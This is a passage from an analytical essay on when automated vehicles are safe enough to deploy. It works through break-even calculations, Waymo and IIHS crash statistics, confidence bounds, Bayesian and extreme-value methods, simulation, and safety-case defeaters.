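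"Every combination" covers only the futures the researchers chose to test, and the model does not predict which of them is likely. It also assumes that a regulator can recognise a vehicle that is 10% safer. Asked how anyone would show this, Kalra answered that no one yet knew (Said, 2017, *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*). The model also leaves out the possibility of a public backlash. Kalra herself thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND discloses that her spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles, and states that he had no influence on the work.

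### How the forecast has held up

Adoption has been far slower than in the 2020 scenario. According to IIHS, a US road safety institute, Waymo drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020, and about 39 million in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share in 2024 was roughly one mile in 75,000. At its 2026 pace, the share is about one in 15,000.

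Waymo nevertheless seems to have made the kind of safety gain that the RAND researchers doubted such a small deployment could produce. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026) cites company figures showing 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over more than 220 million miles. These figures cover injuries in a few cities, and a vehicle sold to consumers nationwide would face much more varied conditions, but they make it harder to argue that a developer must deploy vehicles everywhere before they can become much safer than human drivers.

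The model's conclusion about adoption is better supported. A fleet that drove one in every 15,000 US miles would prevent only about three US deaths a year, even if it never killed anybody.

### A break-even calculation

The strong form of the argument involves extra deaths early on, so it needs its own calculation. All the inputs here are invented. Suppose there are 40,000 road deaths a year, and an early fleet drives 1% of all miles for five years at 1.2 times the human death rate. Human drivers would have caused 400 deaths a year over those miles, and the fleet causes 480. Early release therefore adds 80 deaths a year, or 400 over the five years.

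A mature fleet later drives 20% of all miles at half the human fatality rate, which saves 4,000 lives a year. If early release brings that fleet forward by two years, it saves 8,000 lives. The expected gain equals the loss of 400 lives when the chance of early release having this effect is 400 divided by 8,000, or 5%.

Templeton, in *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development*, makes a similar case with a much less safe vehicle. If it killed someone every million miles, about 80 times the human rate, 100 people would die in its first 100 million miles. A mature fleet driving a trillion miles a year would kill 2,000 people where human drivers would have killed 12,500, so each year of delay would lead to 10,500 more deaths. That figure holds only if releasing a year later also delays mass adoption by a full year. In RAND's two scenarios, a release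 20 years later delays 80% adoption by only ten years, because people take up the safer vehicles faster.

Early deaths might also provoke a ban. Suppose a ban would delay the mature fleet by two years compared with no early release. That delay would lead to 8,000 more deaths, so each percentage point of ban risk would raise the break-even chance by one percentage point. Groves told Said that an unprepared public might put the technology "on ice for 20 years", which in this example would lead to 80,000 more deaths.

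| Chance of a ban | Break-even chance if a ban causes a two-year delay | Break-even chance if a ban causes a 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 5% |
| 1% | 6% | 15% |
| 5% | 10% | 55% |
| 10% | 15% | Cannot break even |
| 25% | 30% | Cannot break even |

So far, serious crashes have stopped individual companies but not the industry, and Waymo has kept growing. Uber suspended its tests after the 2018 death in Tempe. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after another driver had hit her. California regulators fined Cruise for being less than truthful about the crash, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026).

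This record suggests that a 20-year ban is unlikely, but it comes from small fleets. The early fleet in the example would kill 480 people a year, more than one a day. Only 80 of those deaths are extra, but the public would see all 480. Schneier (2025), in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, notes that people treat a death caused by a computer driver differently from one caused by a human, though he expects this to change with experience.

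### Whether early deployment teaches enough

Several things have to go right to reach even a 5% chance. First, public deployment must teach the developer something that supervised testing cannot. Templeton believes that road miles are the main source of improvement, but he also thinks that safety drivers probably speed up development because they gather data on mistakes. He reports that Waymo had by then driven 10 million miles with only one minor at-fault crash. In his view, a prototype with a good safety driver endangers the public less than an ordinary driver does. A vehicle that would be 1.2 times as deadly on its own can therefore drive on the same streets under supervision at much lower risk. Driverless service mostly adds experience of what happens when nobody intervenes and more miles, since fares help to pay for them.

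Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, and the company reportedly found a software problem that could make the cars slow or stop and then drive on (Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*). The fault appeared in public service, which supports the case for deployment. But an attentive safety driver could have noticed the same behaviour, so Waymo needed more driving around school buses, though not necessarily without a safety driver.

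The lessons must also carry over to later systems. Templeton argues that a company can correct a mistake across its whole fleet, and that other developers can learn from serious mistakes because they happen in public. He admits that fixing software often breaks it in surprising ways. Lessons can be lost when a company closes, as Cruise did, and they may not apply to a rival's vehicles if those work so differently that they have other weaknesses.

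Kalra and Templeton compare early vehicles to teenage drivers, who have to drive to improve. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, replies that teenagers are a small share of drivers, become safer within a few years, and share the road with experienced people who compensate for their mistakes. If every car in a city drove like an 18-year-old, the roads could become more dangerous and stay that way for a long time. His objection applies more strongly to a large fleet than to a small one.

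Suppose there is a 50% chance that public service teaches something supervised testing cannot, a 50% chance that the lessons carry over, and, if both happen, a 40% chance that they bring the mature fleet forward by two years. The combined chance is 10%, twice the simple break-even figure, but that would not be enough if the risk of a two-year ban were above 5%.

The calculation also treats the early death rate as known. If the true rate is three times the human one, five years of early driving would cause 4,000 extra deaths, and the break-even chance would rise to 50%. A developer who sees an 80% chance that the rate is 1.2 times the human one and a 20% chance that it is three times the human one should expect 1,120 extra deaths, which makes the break-even chance 14%.

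If a fleet driving 1% of US miles had three times the human death rate, the difference would show within weeks, and somebody would presumably stop it. The death rate of a fleet of Waymo's present size would take much longer to measure. In 200 million miles a year, human drivers would cause about 2.7 deaths, and a fleet with 1.2 times their rate would cause 3.2. It would take decades to tell these rates apart. Kalra describes this as a trade-off between risk and information in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles Amid Uncertainty*, and prefers a graduated approach to regulation.

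The same numbers can be used to make a better argument for early release. A fleet of that size at 1.2 times the human rate would cause about three extra deaths in five years, not 400. If most of the useful lessons come from the first billion miles, the developer has little reason to drive 30 billion miles a year before the vehicles are safer than human drivers.

### Consent, fairness and other ways to save lives

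Even a calculation that favours early deployment does not account for whether the people at risk consented. In the roundtable *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), Widen calls the hope of later improvement a "losses now, gains later" justification for deployment and compares such deployment to using people on the highways as guinea pigs. Unlike patients in a drug trial, pedestrians who cross in front of a robotaxi have not volunteered. Templeton concedes this difference, noting that drugs don't kill people who don't take them.

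He replies that every driver already puts other people at risk, and that the moral question should be about the size of the risk, not about individual deaths. In the example above, 80 extra deaths a year among 340 million Americans would add a risk of about one in four million per person to the existing risk of about one in 8,500 of dying on the road. His reply is a good one if the extra risk is spread evenly, but if all 80 deaths occur in cities with a combined population of 10 million, the extra risk there is one in 125,000.

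Public permission might substitute for individual consent. When a reader complained that people in Chandler, Arizona, had no vote on whether engineers could send robots to make mistakes in their neighbourhood, Templeton answered that Arizona's elected government had set the policy, though he acknowledged that governments sometimes give in to corporate lobbying. Permission also means little if the authorities don't know what they are permitting. Widen criticised a 2021 stock market filing by Aurora, a developer of automated vehicles, for not making clear whether the company would wait until it was very confident that its vehicles were safer than human drivers.

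Another objection is that the people harmed may not be the people who benefit. Koopman and Widen describe early deployment as a transfer of risk between present and future road users, and ask how much to discount later benefits. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 8,000 lives saved 15 years after the early deaths would count as about 5,100, and the break-even chance would rise from 5% to about 8%. Many people would reject this adjustment because it treats a later life as worth less.

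Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, expects automated vehicles to be a luxury at first, so the people in ordinary cars will on average be poorer. He worries that these people will bear more of the harm in unavoidable crashes if manufacturers program automated vehicles to protect their occupants above everyone else. In one of his examples, a bus carrying 31 people swerves into the path of an automated car with one occupant. If the car stays in its lane, there is a 90% chance that the bus will go over a cliff, killing everyone on it. If the car hits the cliff wall instead, its occupant has a 10% chance of dying. Staying in the lane to protect the occupant would reduce the expected deaths in the car by 0.1 and add about 28 on the bus.

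Berkey objects to a way of programming the vehicles that a developer could avoid while still releasing early. Templeton would pay special attention to the risks that pedestrians and other outsiders face, and suggests higher liability for harming them than for harming willing passengers. He also points out that many of the people saved later will be pedestrians. Higher liability would give companies a reason to be careful, though it would not help people who had already been killed.

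Other safety measures could save some of the same lives without an experimental fleet. In the roundtable, Koopman says automatic emergency braking is likely to do more for safety in the short term, because manufacturers can put it in all new cars now. It also makes human drivers safer, which reduces the fleet's advantage over them. If such measures cut the human death rate by a quarter before the mature fleet arrives, and the fleet's own rate stays at half of today's human rate, the fleet saves 2,000 lives a year instead of 4,000. The break-even chance then doubles to 10%.

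Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, go further, suggesting that promoters may be selling a solution to a problem that had been declining steadily since US road deaths peaked in 1972. But annual deaths rose from about 35,000 in 2015 to more than 40,000 in 2023. Advocates can also answer that a country can have both better brakes and automated vehicles, unless one takes money or political attention from the other.

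### When the vehicles already beat human drivers

Most of these objections weaken if the early fleet is safer than human drivers from the start. If the fleet in the example has half the human death rate, it saves 200 lives a year, or 1,000 in five years, even if the developer learns nothing from the release. A two-year ban would still lead to 8,000 more deaths, so the chance of a ban would have to be below 12.5% for release to save lives overall. However, fewer deaths should also make a ban less likely.

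Some people conclude that deploying automated vehicles is a moral duty. In May 2026 the doctors Jonathan Slotkin and Eric Topol organised an open letter, initially signed by 18 other clinicians, that urged US authorities to clear a regulatory path for the vehicles (Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026)). In an earlier essay, which Schneier quotes, Slotkin compared the situation to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the benefit is overwhelming. Templeton argues that caution now needs a justification just as risk does, and estimates that each year of delay leads to 10,000 to 20,000 American deaths.

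The medical comparison supports a narrower duty than the letter's general appeal suggests. When researchers stop a trial early, they have learned only that one drug works for the kind of patient they studied. Waymo's record is likewise a reason to let Waymo operate in conditions like those it has already driven in, but not to release every automated vehicle. Koopman adds that no company yet has enough data for a credible conclusion about deaths. But he sees no reason to hold back a vehicle that meets every safety constraint, even if it is not perfect.

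Koopman also warns that cheap robotaxis could increase total driving and draw people away from safer public transport. A fleet with half the human death rate per mile would not reduce deaths if it drove two miles for every mile of human driving it replaced.

Families for Safe Streets, a group founded by crash victims and their relatives, wants a much higher standard than the human average. In Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026), the group likens using human drivers as the benchmark to judging a seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. Its framework, *Safety First, Always*, would require a tenfold reduction in deaths, injuries and crashes before full commercial deployment, and no increase in any single operating environment. Changing Lanes, whose author contributed to the framework, calls the RAND model the strongest objection to it.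 To address that objection, the framework would allow supervised pilots earlier, for example once a vehicle is two or four times as safe as human drivers.

Changing Lanes argues that the tenfold standard is reasonable because Waymo already meets it. Waymo does meet it for serious-injury crashes, but the 82% reduction that Changing Lanes cites for all injury crashes is less than sixfold. The mature fleet in the example, which saves 4,000 lives a year at half the human death rate, would qualify only for a pilot. Whether the higher standard saves lives therefore depends on how many developers can reach it and how soon.

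## Working out what driving data can show

An upper bound on a crash rate is easiest to calculate for a fleet that has had no crashes. The same method extends to fleets such as Waymo's that have had a few.

### What a clean record shows

If a fleet has a constant rate of λ crashes per mile and its crashes occur independently, the number of crashes in T miles follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of none is *e* to the power −λT. The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of no crashes. Setting *e* to the power −λT equal to 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3.0, so the bound is about 3/T. After 10 million miles without a crash, a developer can rule out rates above about 0.3 crashes per million miles with 95% confidence.

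*Driving to Safety*, a RAND study (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), applied this bound to deaths, using a US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet must drive 275 million miles (3 divided by the rate) without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. At the higher rate of one death per 74 million miles, the distance is 222 million miles.

One death in T miles raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the fatality rate from 3/T to 4.7/T, so the distance needed to show that a fleet is at least as safe as human drivers rises from 275 million miles to 435 million. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving the first 275 million miles without a death. A developer therefore needs a vehicle much safer than human drivers to have a good chance of meeting the standard at that distance.

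Modest improvements take far more miles to show. In 10 billion miles, human drivers would cause 109 deaths and an ADS that is 20% safer would cause 87. Counts of this size commonly vary by nine or ten through chance, so a gap of 22 is only just large enough to detect. The table gives how far an ADS would have to drive to have roughly an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is safer than human drivers.

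| True reduction in the death rate | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 billion miles |
| 50% | 1.8 billion miles |
| 20% | 13 billion miles |
| 10% | 55 billion miles |

Halving the size of an improvement roughly quadruples the driving distance needed to demonstrate it. At Waymo's 2026 pace of about 200 million miles a year, demonstrating a 20% reduction in deaths would take 65 years. Large improvements in more frequent kinds of harm are much easier to demonstrate, and Waymo's record on serious injuries is an example.

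### Waymo's record on serious injuries

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human benchmark over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, a reduction of 95%. These figures imply that Waymo had about 3 such crashes and that human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

The lower limit of the exact 95% Poisson interval for three events is 0.62, the average at which three or more events would have a 2.5% chance. The upper limit is 8.77, the average at which three or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. Dividing both by 271.3 million miles gives an interval of 0.002 to 0.032 serious crashes per million miles. Even the upper limit is about 85% below the human benchmark of 0.21.

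There is much less evidence for some cities than for others. The expected crash counts below come from Waymo's rounded benchmarks, and the observed counts come from its percentage reductions.

| Place | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Chance of a result this good at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 32 | 2 | under 0.01% |
| Los Angeles | 10 | 0 | under 0.01% |
| Phoenix | 9 | 1 | 0.1% |
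| Austin | 3.6 | 0 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 1.9 | 0 | 15% |

The Atlanta fleet has had no serious-injury crashes so far, but this is weak evidence of safety because a fleet of average human drivers would have had a 15% chance of the same record. The Atlanta data on injuries of any severity are already convincing, with about 7 crashes compared with 56 expected.

Waymo may have missed some serious crashes. It takes injury severity from the police report, and marks a case "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. Waymo (2026) published figures up to March that also imply three serious crashes, so it apparently recorded none in the next 50 million miles. It may still be waiting for police reports on some recent cases. Waymo requests these reports only for crashes that its own filings label serious or fatal, so it could miss injuries that the police rated as more severe than it did.

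Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, counted the Waymo crashes that federal files list with hospital treatment from June 2025 to July 2026. Four were labelled "serious" and nine "moderate". A pessimistic calculation adds all 13 to the three published events. The total of 16 raises the upper end of the interval to 0.096 per million miles, which is still less than half the benchmark.

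### What the record shows about deaths

Two people appear to have died in crashes involving driverless Waymos up to June 2026. NBC Bay Area reported that the first died in San Francisco in January 2025, in a multi-vehicle collision in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. The second died in Tempe in September 2025. By Waymo's account, a motorcycle struck the rear corner of a car that had slowed to turn, and a second vehicle then hit the rider. Reyes found nothing establishing that a Waymo caused either death. Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths regardless of fault, so these are probably two of its three events.

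Reyes's page is an unofficial count from a law firm that seeks crash victims as clients. But it is consistent with the federal crash reports for July 2021 to December 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found no fatal crash involving any company's automated vehicle in those reports.

Waymo's vehicles were involved in two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, or one per 136 million miles. The 95% interval runs from one per 38 million miles to one per 1.1 billion. The national death rate is a poor comparison because it counts people killed, not vehicles involved, and includes freeways. Teoh and colleagues give a better one. Human drivers in the urban areas they studied were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion non-freeway miles, or 0.022 per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3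 million miles.

The best estimate is therefore that Waymo's cars are involved in two thirds fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. But a fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, so the result just misses the usual 95% standard. The expected six is also approximate, because the human miles were distributed differently across cities from Waymo's.

One more death can change this result noticeably. According to the preliminary police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, an SUV in Dallas hit a man in August 2026. He fell into the opposite lane, where he and a Waymo then collided. Waymo said its car had slowed to about 5 miles per hour, and Axios cites a Forbes report that police found nobody at fault. Adding this crash and roughly 36 million more miles brings the count to three, against almost seven expected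 at the human rate. The chance of so few at that rate rises from 6% to about 10%.

Leaving out crashes that were not Waymo's fault would be fair only if the benchmark also left out crashes in which the human driver was not at fault. Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

### An independent count

Waymo chose the methods for its own comparison, so the study by Teoh and colleagues at IIHS, the road safety institute, is a useful outside check. Companies have to report even very minor contacts to NHTSA, whereas people often don't report actual crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this by raising the injury rate for human driving. The IIHS researchers instead removed automated vehicle crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

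The researchers began with 1,692 federal records and removed duplicates to leave 977 incidents. They then excluded cases on private property, cases under manual driving, events that were not really crashes and two with unusable descriptions. For each of the remaining 736, they read the description and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the cases where they did not. They counted a "maybe" as a yes, which made the results less favourable to the automated vehicles.

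Only 159 crashes passed this test, and 64 of them involved driverless Waymos. Waymo drove 50 million miles in the period, so its rate was 1.28 such crashes per million miles. The human rate in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, was 4.06. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The amount of human driving data hardly affects the uncertainty when comparing crash rates over 50 million automated miles and 222 billion human-driven miles. The relative uncertainty in the ratio of the two rates is approximately the square root of 1/64 + 1/900,509, or 12.5%, where the denominators are the two crash counts. With only 900 human crashes, it would be 12.9%. Waymo also finds, using its own data, that the interval hardly changes once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles.

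The IIHS study's estimates for smaller categories are much less certain. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 3% higher in Austin, where it had two crashes in about half a million miles. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, though the interval for the second estimate just includes no difference. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, but this estimate is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from a 62% reduction to nearly four times the human rate. Waymo's later comparison found nine injury crashes involving cyclists against 65 expected, which suggests a large reduction.

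Judging which crashes people would report is subjective, so the researchers checked their judgements by looking for signs of police involvement in the federal records. They found such signs in 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable and in 16% of the others, which suggests that their judgement was reasonable but imperfect. The study is only partly independent because the mileage data came from Waymo. No national rule requires companies to publish their mileage.

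Both studies show fewer crashes, but they differ on the size of the reduction in San Francisco. The IIHS figure for human injury crashes in Phoenix is 1.33 per million miles. Adding Waymo's 47% correction for unreported crashes gives 1.95, the same as Waymo's benchmark. In San Francisco the same calculation gives 1.87, but Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The IIHS figure covers a region that includes Oakland, while Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods its cars visit most, which probably explains much of the gap. Waymo's injury rate of 0.67 would be 64% below the adjusted regional figure and 90% below Waymo's benchmark. The local benchmark is closer to Waymo's actual driving, but the choice of benchmark accounts for a large part of the reported benefit.

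### When past miles are a poor guide

All these intervals are based on the assumption that Waymo's miles and the human miles are comparable, and using them to forecast also means assuming that future driving will resemble the past.

Waymo combines the results of every software version since it began driverless service. It notes that most of the miles are recent, and that dividing them by version would leave less data for each. This makes it hard to check an individual update. At 4 million miles a week, a version that lasts a month covers about 17 million miles. If it has no serious-injury crash, the upper bound on its rate of such crashes is 3/17, or 0.18 per million miles, which is barely below the human benchmark.

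Less severe crashes provide a faster check. At its usual rate, Waymo would have about 11 injury crashes in those 17 million miles, so 23 would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong. A developer could catch a general decline in safety this way within a month, but a fault that appears only in rare conditions might not change the monthly count. In April 2026, an empty Waymo entered a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway, according to the AI Incident Database. The car had detected the water but drove on at reduced speed. Nobody was hurt, so the event did not affect the injury statistics, but Waymo later recalled 3,791 driving systems.

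Waymo's miles might also have been easier than those in the benchmark. In the IIHS study, nearly half of its crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. But 41% of its crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers. These figures can't show whose miles were easier, because nobody has published how many miles each group drove in those conditions. Waymo's weighting by neighbourhood adjusts for some of the difference in driving conditions.

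Robotaxis also travel empty between trips, so there are fewer people in them to be hurt. Of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS count, 31 had no occupants. Of the crashes with an empty car, 19% involved an injury or possible injury, compared with 45% of the others. Empty trips explain part of the lower injury rate, but they cannot explain why Waymo also has 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys, since its airbags work whether or not anybody is inside.

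Unreported human crashes bias the comparison in the other direction. Waymo corrects for them in its count of all injury crashes but not in its counts of serious injuries or airbag deployments, so the true human rates for those are probably higher than its benchmarks. It no longer compares minor-damage crashes with a human benchmark. Waymo (2025) explains that since June 2025 NHTSA has required companies to report a crash without injuries only if it causes more than $1,000 of damage, involves a single vehicle, or involves the automated vehicle striking something. Companies therefore report minor crashes in which their vehicle hit something more fully than those in which another vehicle hit it, and no human benchmark follows the same rule.

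Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes that a Waymo may contribute to without touching anyone, such as when a robotaxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other. Police data on human drivers exclude such crashes too, so the rule is consistent. But it would hide harm if automated vehicles stop more often than human drivers do in places where other drivers don't expect it.

Freeways and new cities require separate evidence. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because it has driven few miles on them, and it covers five areas, none of which gets much snow. A fleet that enters a new city with a true serious-injury rate of 0.01 per million miles would need to drive 15 million miles there to show that its rate is below a benchmark of 0.20. Until then, the safety case for that city depends on arguing that its streets resemble those where the fleet already drives. Waymo's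 consistent results across its five areas support such an argument, but the San Antonio flood shows that a new place can have conditions the others lacked.

Waymo's record is still weaker evidence about other operators' safety. Even if Tesla's first million unsupervised miles had included no serious-injury crashes, the upper bound on its rate of such crashes would be 3 per million miles, about 14 times Waymo's benchmark. Teoh and colleagues found 41 driverless Cruise crashes that people might have reported, but they could not calculate a rate without Cruise's mileage.

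### Combining prior evidence with mileage

A developer usually has evidence of safety besides mileage, such as track tests, design analysis and the record of an earlier version. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with road data. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible crash rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate. But no one has good grounds for such a detailed prior. Analysts often choose one for mathematical convenience, which can introduce optimism that no evidence supports.

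Zhao, Strigini and colleagues (2020) offer an alternative they call conservative Bayesian inference in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. The assessor states only the part of the prior she can defend. The method then considers every prior consistent with that part and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives after taking the data into account.

In the simplest version, *p* is the rate that the ADS must not exceed and *ε* is a lower rate that its developer aimed for. The assessor believes with probability *θ* that the true rate is no higher than *ε*. After T miles without an event, her confidence that the rate is no higher than *p* is at least

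*θe*^(−*ε*T) / [*θe*^(−*ε*T) + (1 − *θ*)*e*^(−*p*T)]

The proof consists of finding the least favourable prior, which is the one that gives the least confidence while still fitting the assessor's statement. A clean record is less likely at higher crash rates, so this prior places all of *θ* at *ε*, the highest rate that still meets the developer's aim. It places the remaining probability just above *p*, because a clean record is most likely there among the rates that are too high. Applying Bayes' theorem to those two rates gives the formula.

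Suppose the ADS must match the human rate of 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, and the assessor is 90% sure that it is at least ten times as safe as human drivers. After 38 million miles without a fatal crash, she can be at least 95% confident that it is no worse than they are. The 3/T bound, which ignores prior evidence, would require 136 million miles. If she were only 50% sure at the start, she would need 149 million, so a weak prior gives no advantage under this method.

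After a fatal crash, the least favourable prior could place *θ* at a rate of zero, where such a crash is impossible, and the assessor's confidence would fall to zero. Zhao and colleagues therefore let her also state a lowest possible rate. She has good reason to do so for automated vehicles, because other people will sometimes crash into even a perfect one. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes that involved an injury or a deployed airbag, and found that many included serious mistakes by other drivers.

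For Waymo's two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the result depends heavily on that lowest rate. An assessor who was 90% sure beforehand that Waymo was at least ten times as safe as human drivers would end with the following minimum confidence that it is no worse than they are:

| Lowest rate the assessor considers possible | Minimum confidence afterwards |
|---|---|
| A hundredth of the human rate | 25% |
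| A twentieth of the human rate | 87% |
| A tenth of the human rate | 95% |

Confidence can fall to 25% even though the fleet has had only a third of the expected fatal crashes, because the least favourable prior in the first row treats a safe vehicle as a hundred times safer than human drivers. Such a vehicle would hardly ever have two fatal crashes in this distance. Few people would hold that prior, but the method gives the minimum confidence. The assessor can use a large gap between the rows to decide which assumption to investigate next.

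The main objection is that somebody still has to choose the 90%. The mathematics prevents the assessor from adding unsupported detail, but it cannot show whether her starting belief, which depends on her confidence in the safety argument, is reasonable. The formula also assumes a constant crash rate, so software updates and new cities cause the same problem as they do for the simpler bounds.

### Estimating crashes from near misses

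Near misses are much more frequent than crashes, so even a small fleet can record many of them. Researchers can estimate crash rates from near misses using extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate rare floods from records of ordinary high water.

The analyst first chooses a measure of how close each encounter came to a collision. One option is the time to collision, meaning the seconds left before impact if nobody changed course or speed. She then sets a threshold, such as one second, and records how far each closer encounter fell below it. A crash corresponds to a shortfall of the full second. Under fairly general conditions, shortfalls beyond an extreme enough threshold follow a generalised Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a shortfall greater than *y* is

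(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*)

The scale *σ* describes how large the shortfalls typically are, and the shape *ξ* describes how quickly the chance of larger ones decreases. When *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes *e*^(−*y*/*σ*).

In an invented example, a fleet has 1,000 encounters below one second in a million miles, and *σ* is 0.1 seconds. If *ξ* is zero, the chance that such an encounter ends in a crash is *e*^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. This gives an estimated crash rate of 0.045 per million miles, even though the fleet would probably have had no crashes in that distance.

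However, small errors in the shape, *ξ*, have large effects on the estimate, which rises to 0.30 crashes per million miles if *ξ* is 0.05 and falls to about 0.001 if it is −0.05. With 1,000 near misses, the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.03, so the analyst could hardly distinguish these cases. With 40,000 near misses, collected over forty million miles, the analyst could narrow *ξ* to about 0.01 either side of zero. If the scale stays fixed, this gives a useful estimate of 0.027 to 0.073 crashes per million miles.

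*Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson, 2017) found that different measures of how close a vehicle came to a collision can lead to different conclusions from the same driving. A developer can test a measure by using it to predict the number of minor collisions and comparing the prediction with the number the fleet later has.

A more basic problem is that near misses can help predict crashes only if the crashes are more extreme versions of the same events. This is plausible when a car brakes a little late behind another one, but much less so when the ADS fails to detect a person at all. A vehicle that cannot recognise people in yellow clothing may pass none of them closely for months, then hit the first one who steps in front of it. Its earlier near misses would have had other causes, so they would not have helped predict this crash.

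### What simulation can and cannot add

Simulation lets a developer repeat a dangerous encounter thousands of times without endangering anyone. It is most informative when combined with road data. Road data show how often each type of encounter occurs, and simulation shows how often the ADS crashes in it. Multiplying the two for each type and summing over all types gives an estimated crash rate.

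Suppose other cars cut in sharply 100 times per million miles, and the ADS crashes in 2 of a million simulated cut-ins. The estimated rate of cut-in crashes is 0.0002 per million miles. To trust this figure, the developer has to show that the simulator matches reality. If she repeats 200 of the cut-ins on a test track and the results agree every time, the 3/T rule applies again. The simulator could still be wrong in up to 1.5% of cases (3/200). In the worst case, every mismatch would be a crash that the simulator missed, and the true rate could be 1.5 per million miles. More track tests would lower that bound, and so would a good explanation of why any mismatches should be harmless, but a million more simulated runs would not.

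Experiments with a self-driving golf cart show how such mismatches arise. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) describes tests of the cart in a fully virtual environment and on rollers in a laboratory. In the laboratory, the cart's vision system often classified a panel with a picture of a car on it as a bed, probably because of the white space around the picture. The cart also failed to detect some obstacles in its camera's blind spot, and after a single braking instruction it could not accelerate again until it had stopped completely.

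None of these problems had appeared in the virtual tests, which focused on the control software and relied on assumptions about how the bought-in equipment would behave. The simulator was also too slow to model the whole laser scanner, and its timing varied from run to run, so the same test could give different results. This matters for software updates, because a developer who repeats a test after a change needs to know that the change caused any difference in the results. Bloomfield and colleagues studied an early prototype with off-the-shelf software, and large companies have much better simulators. The study's results still support testing at several levels, because the laboratory introduced errors too, for example by using an unrealistic picture of the car.

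Simulation can also provide some evidence about deaths before a fleet has driven far enough. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its own software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results suggest that the software would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause now. They cannot show how many new deaths it would cause, because crashes between human drivers contain no examples of mistakes that only an ADS would make.

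## Recording doubts in the safety case

Neither mileage nor simulation can reveal every hazard that engineers failed to think of. Before release, a developer can at least write down the specific reasons why its safety case might be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters, and deal with each of them. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) compares a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system, because engineers have to search for both deliberately.

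Engineers have always questioned their own arguments, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that they often do so only implicitly. A reviewer then can't tell which doubts the team considered, and neither can an engineer who changes the software two years later.

### A claim about large animals

The system that Volvo tested in Australia in 2017 had been trained on deer and elk, and it had trouble with kangaroos. The hypothetical safety case below shows how recording a doubt could expose such a problem before a road test. In its first version, the claim is that the ADS brakes for large animals. The evidence is 3,000 simulated encounters with deer and elk and 60 track tests with dummies, all without a collision. The argument is that the ADS passed every test, so it brakes for large animals.

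The team first rewrites the claim to include its limits: on sealed rural roads in the Australian ODD, at up to 80 kilometres per hour, the ADS avoids hitting any animal over 30 kilograms that is visible at least 50 metres ahead. The distance is set at 50 metres because the ADS needs about 46 metres to stop from 80 kilometres per hour, if it reacts in half a second and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The new wording already exposes a gap in the evidence, because the claim covers kangaroos, which the tests don't include.

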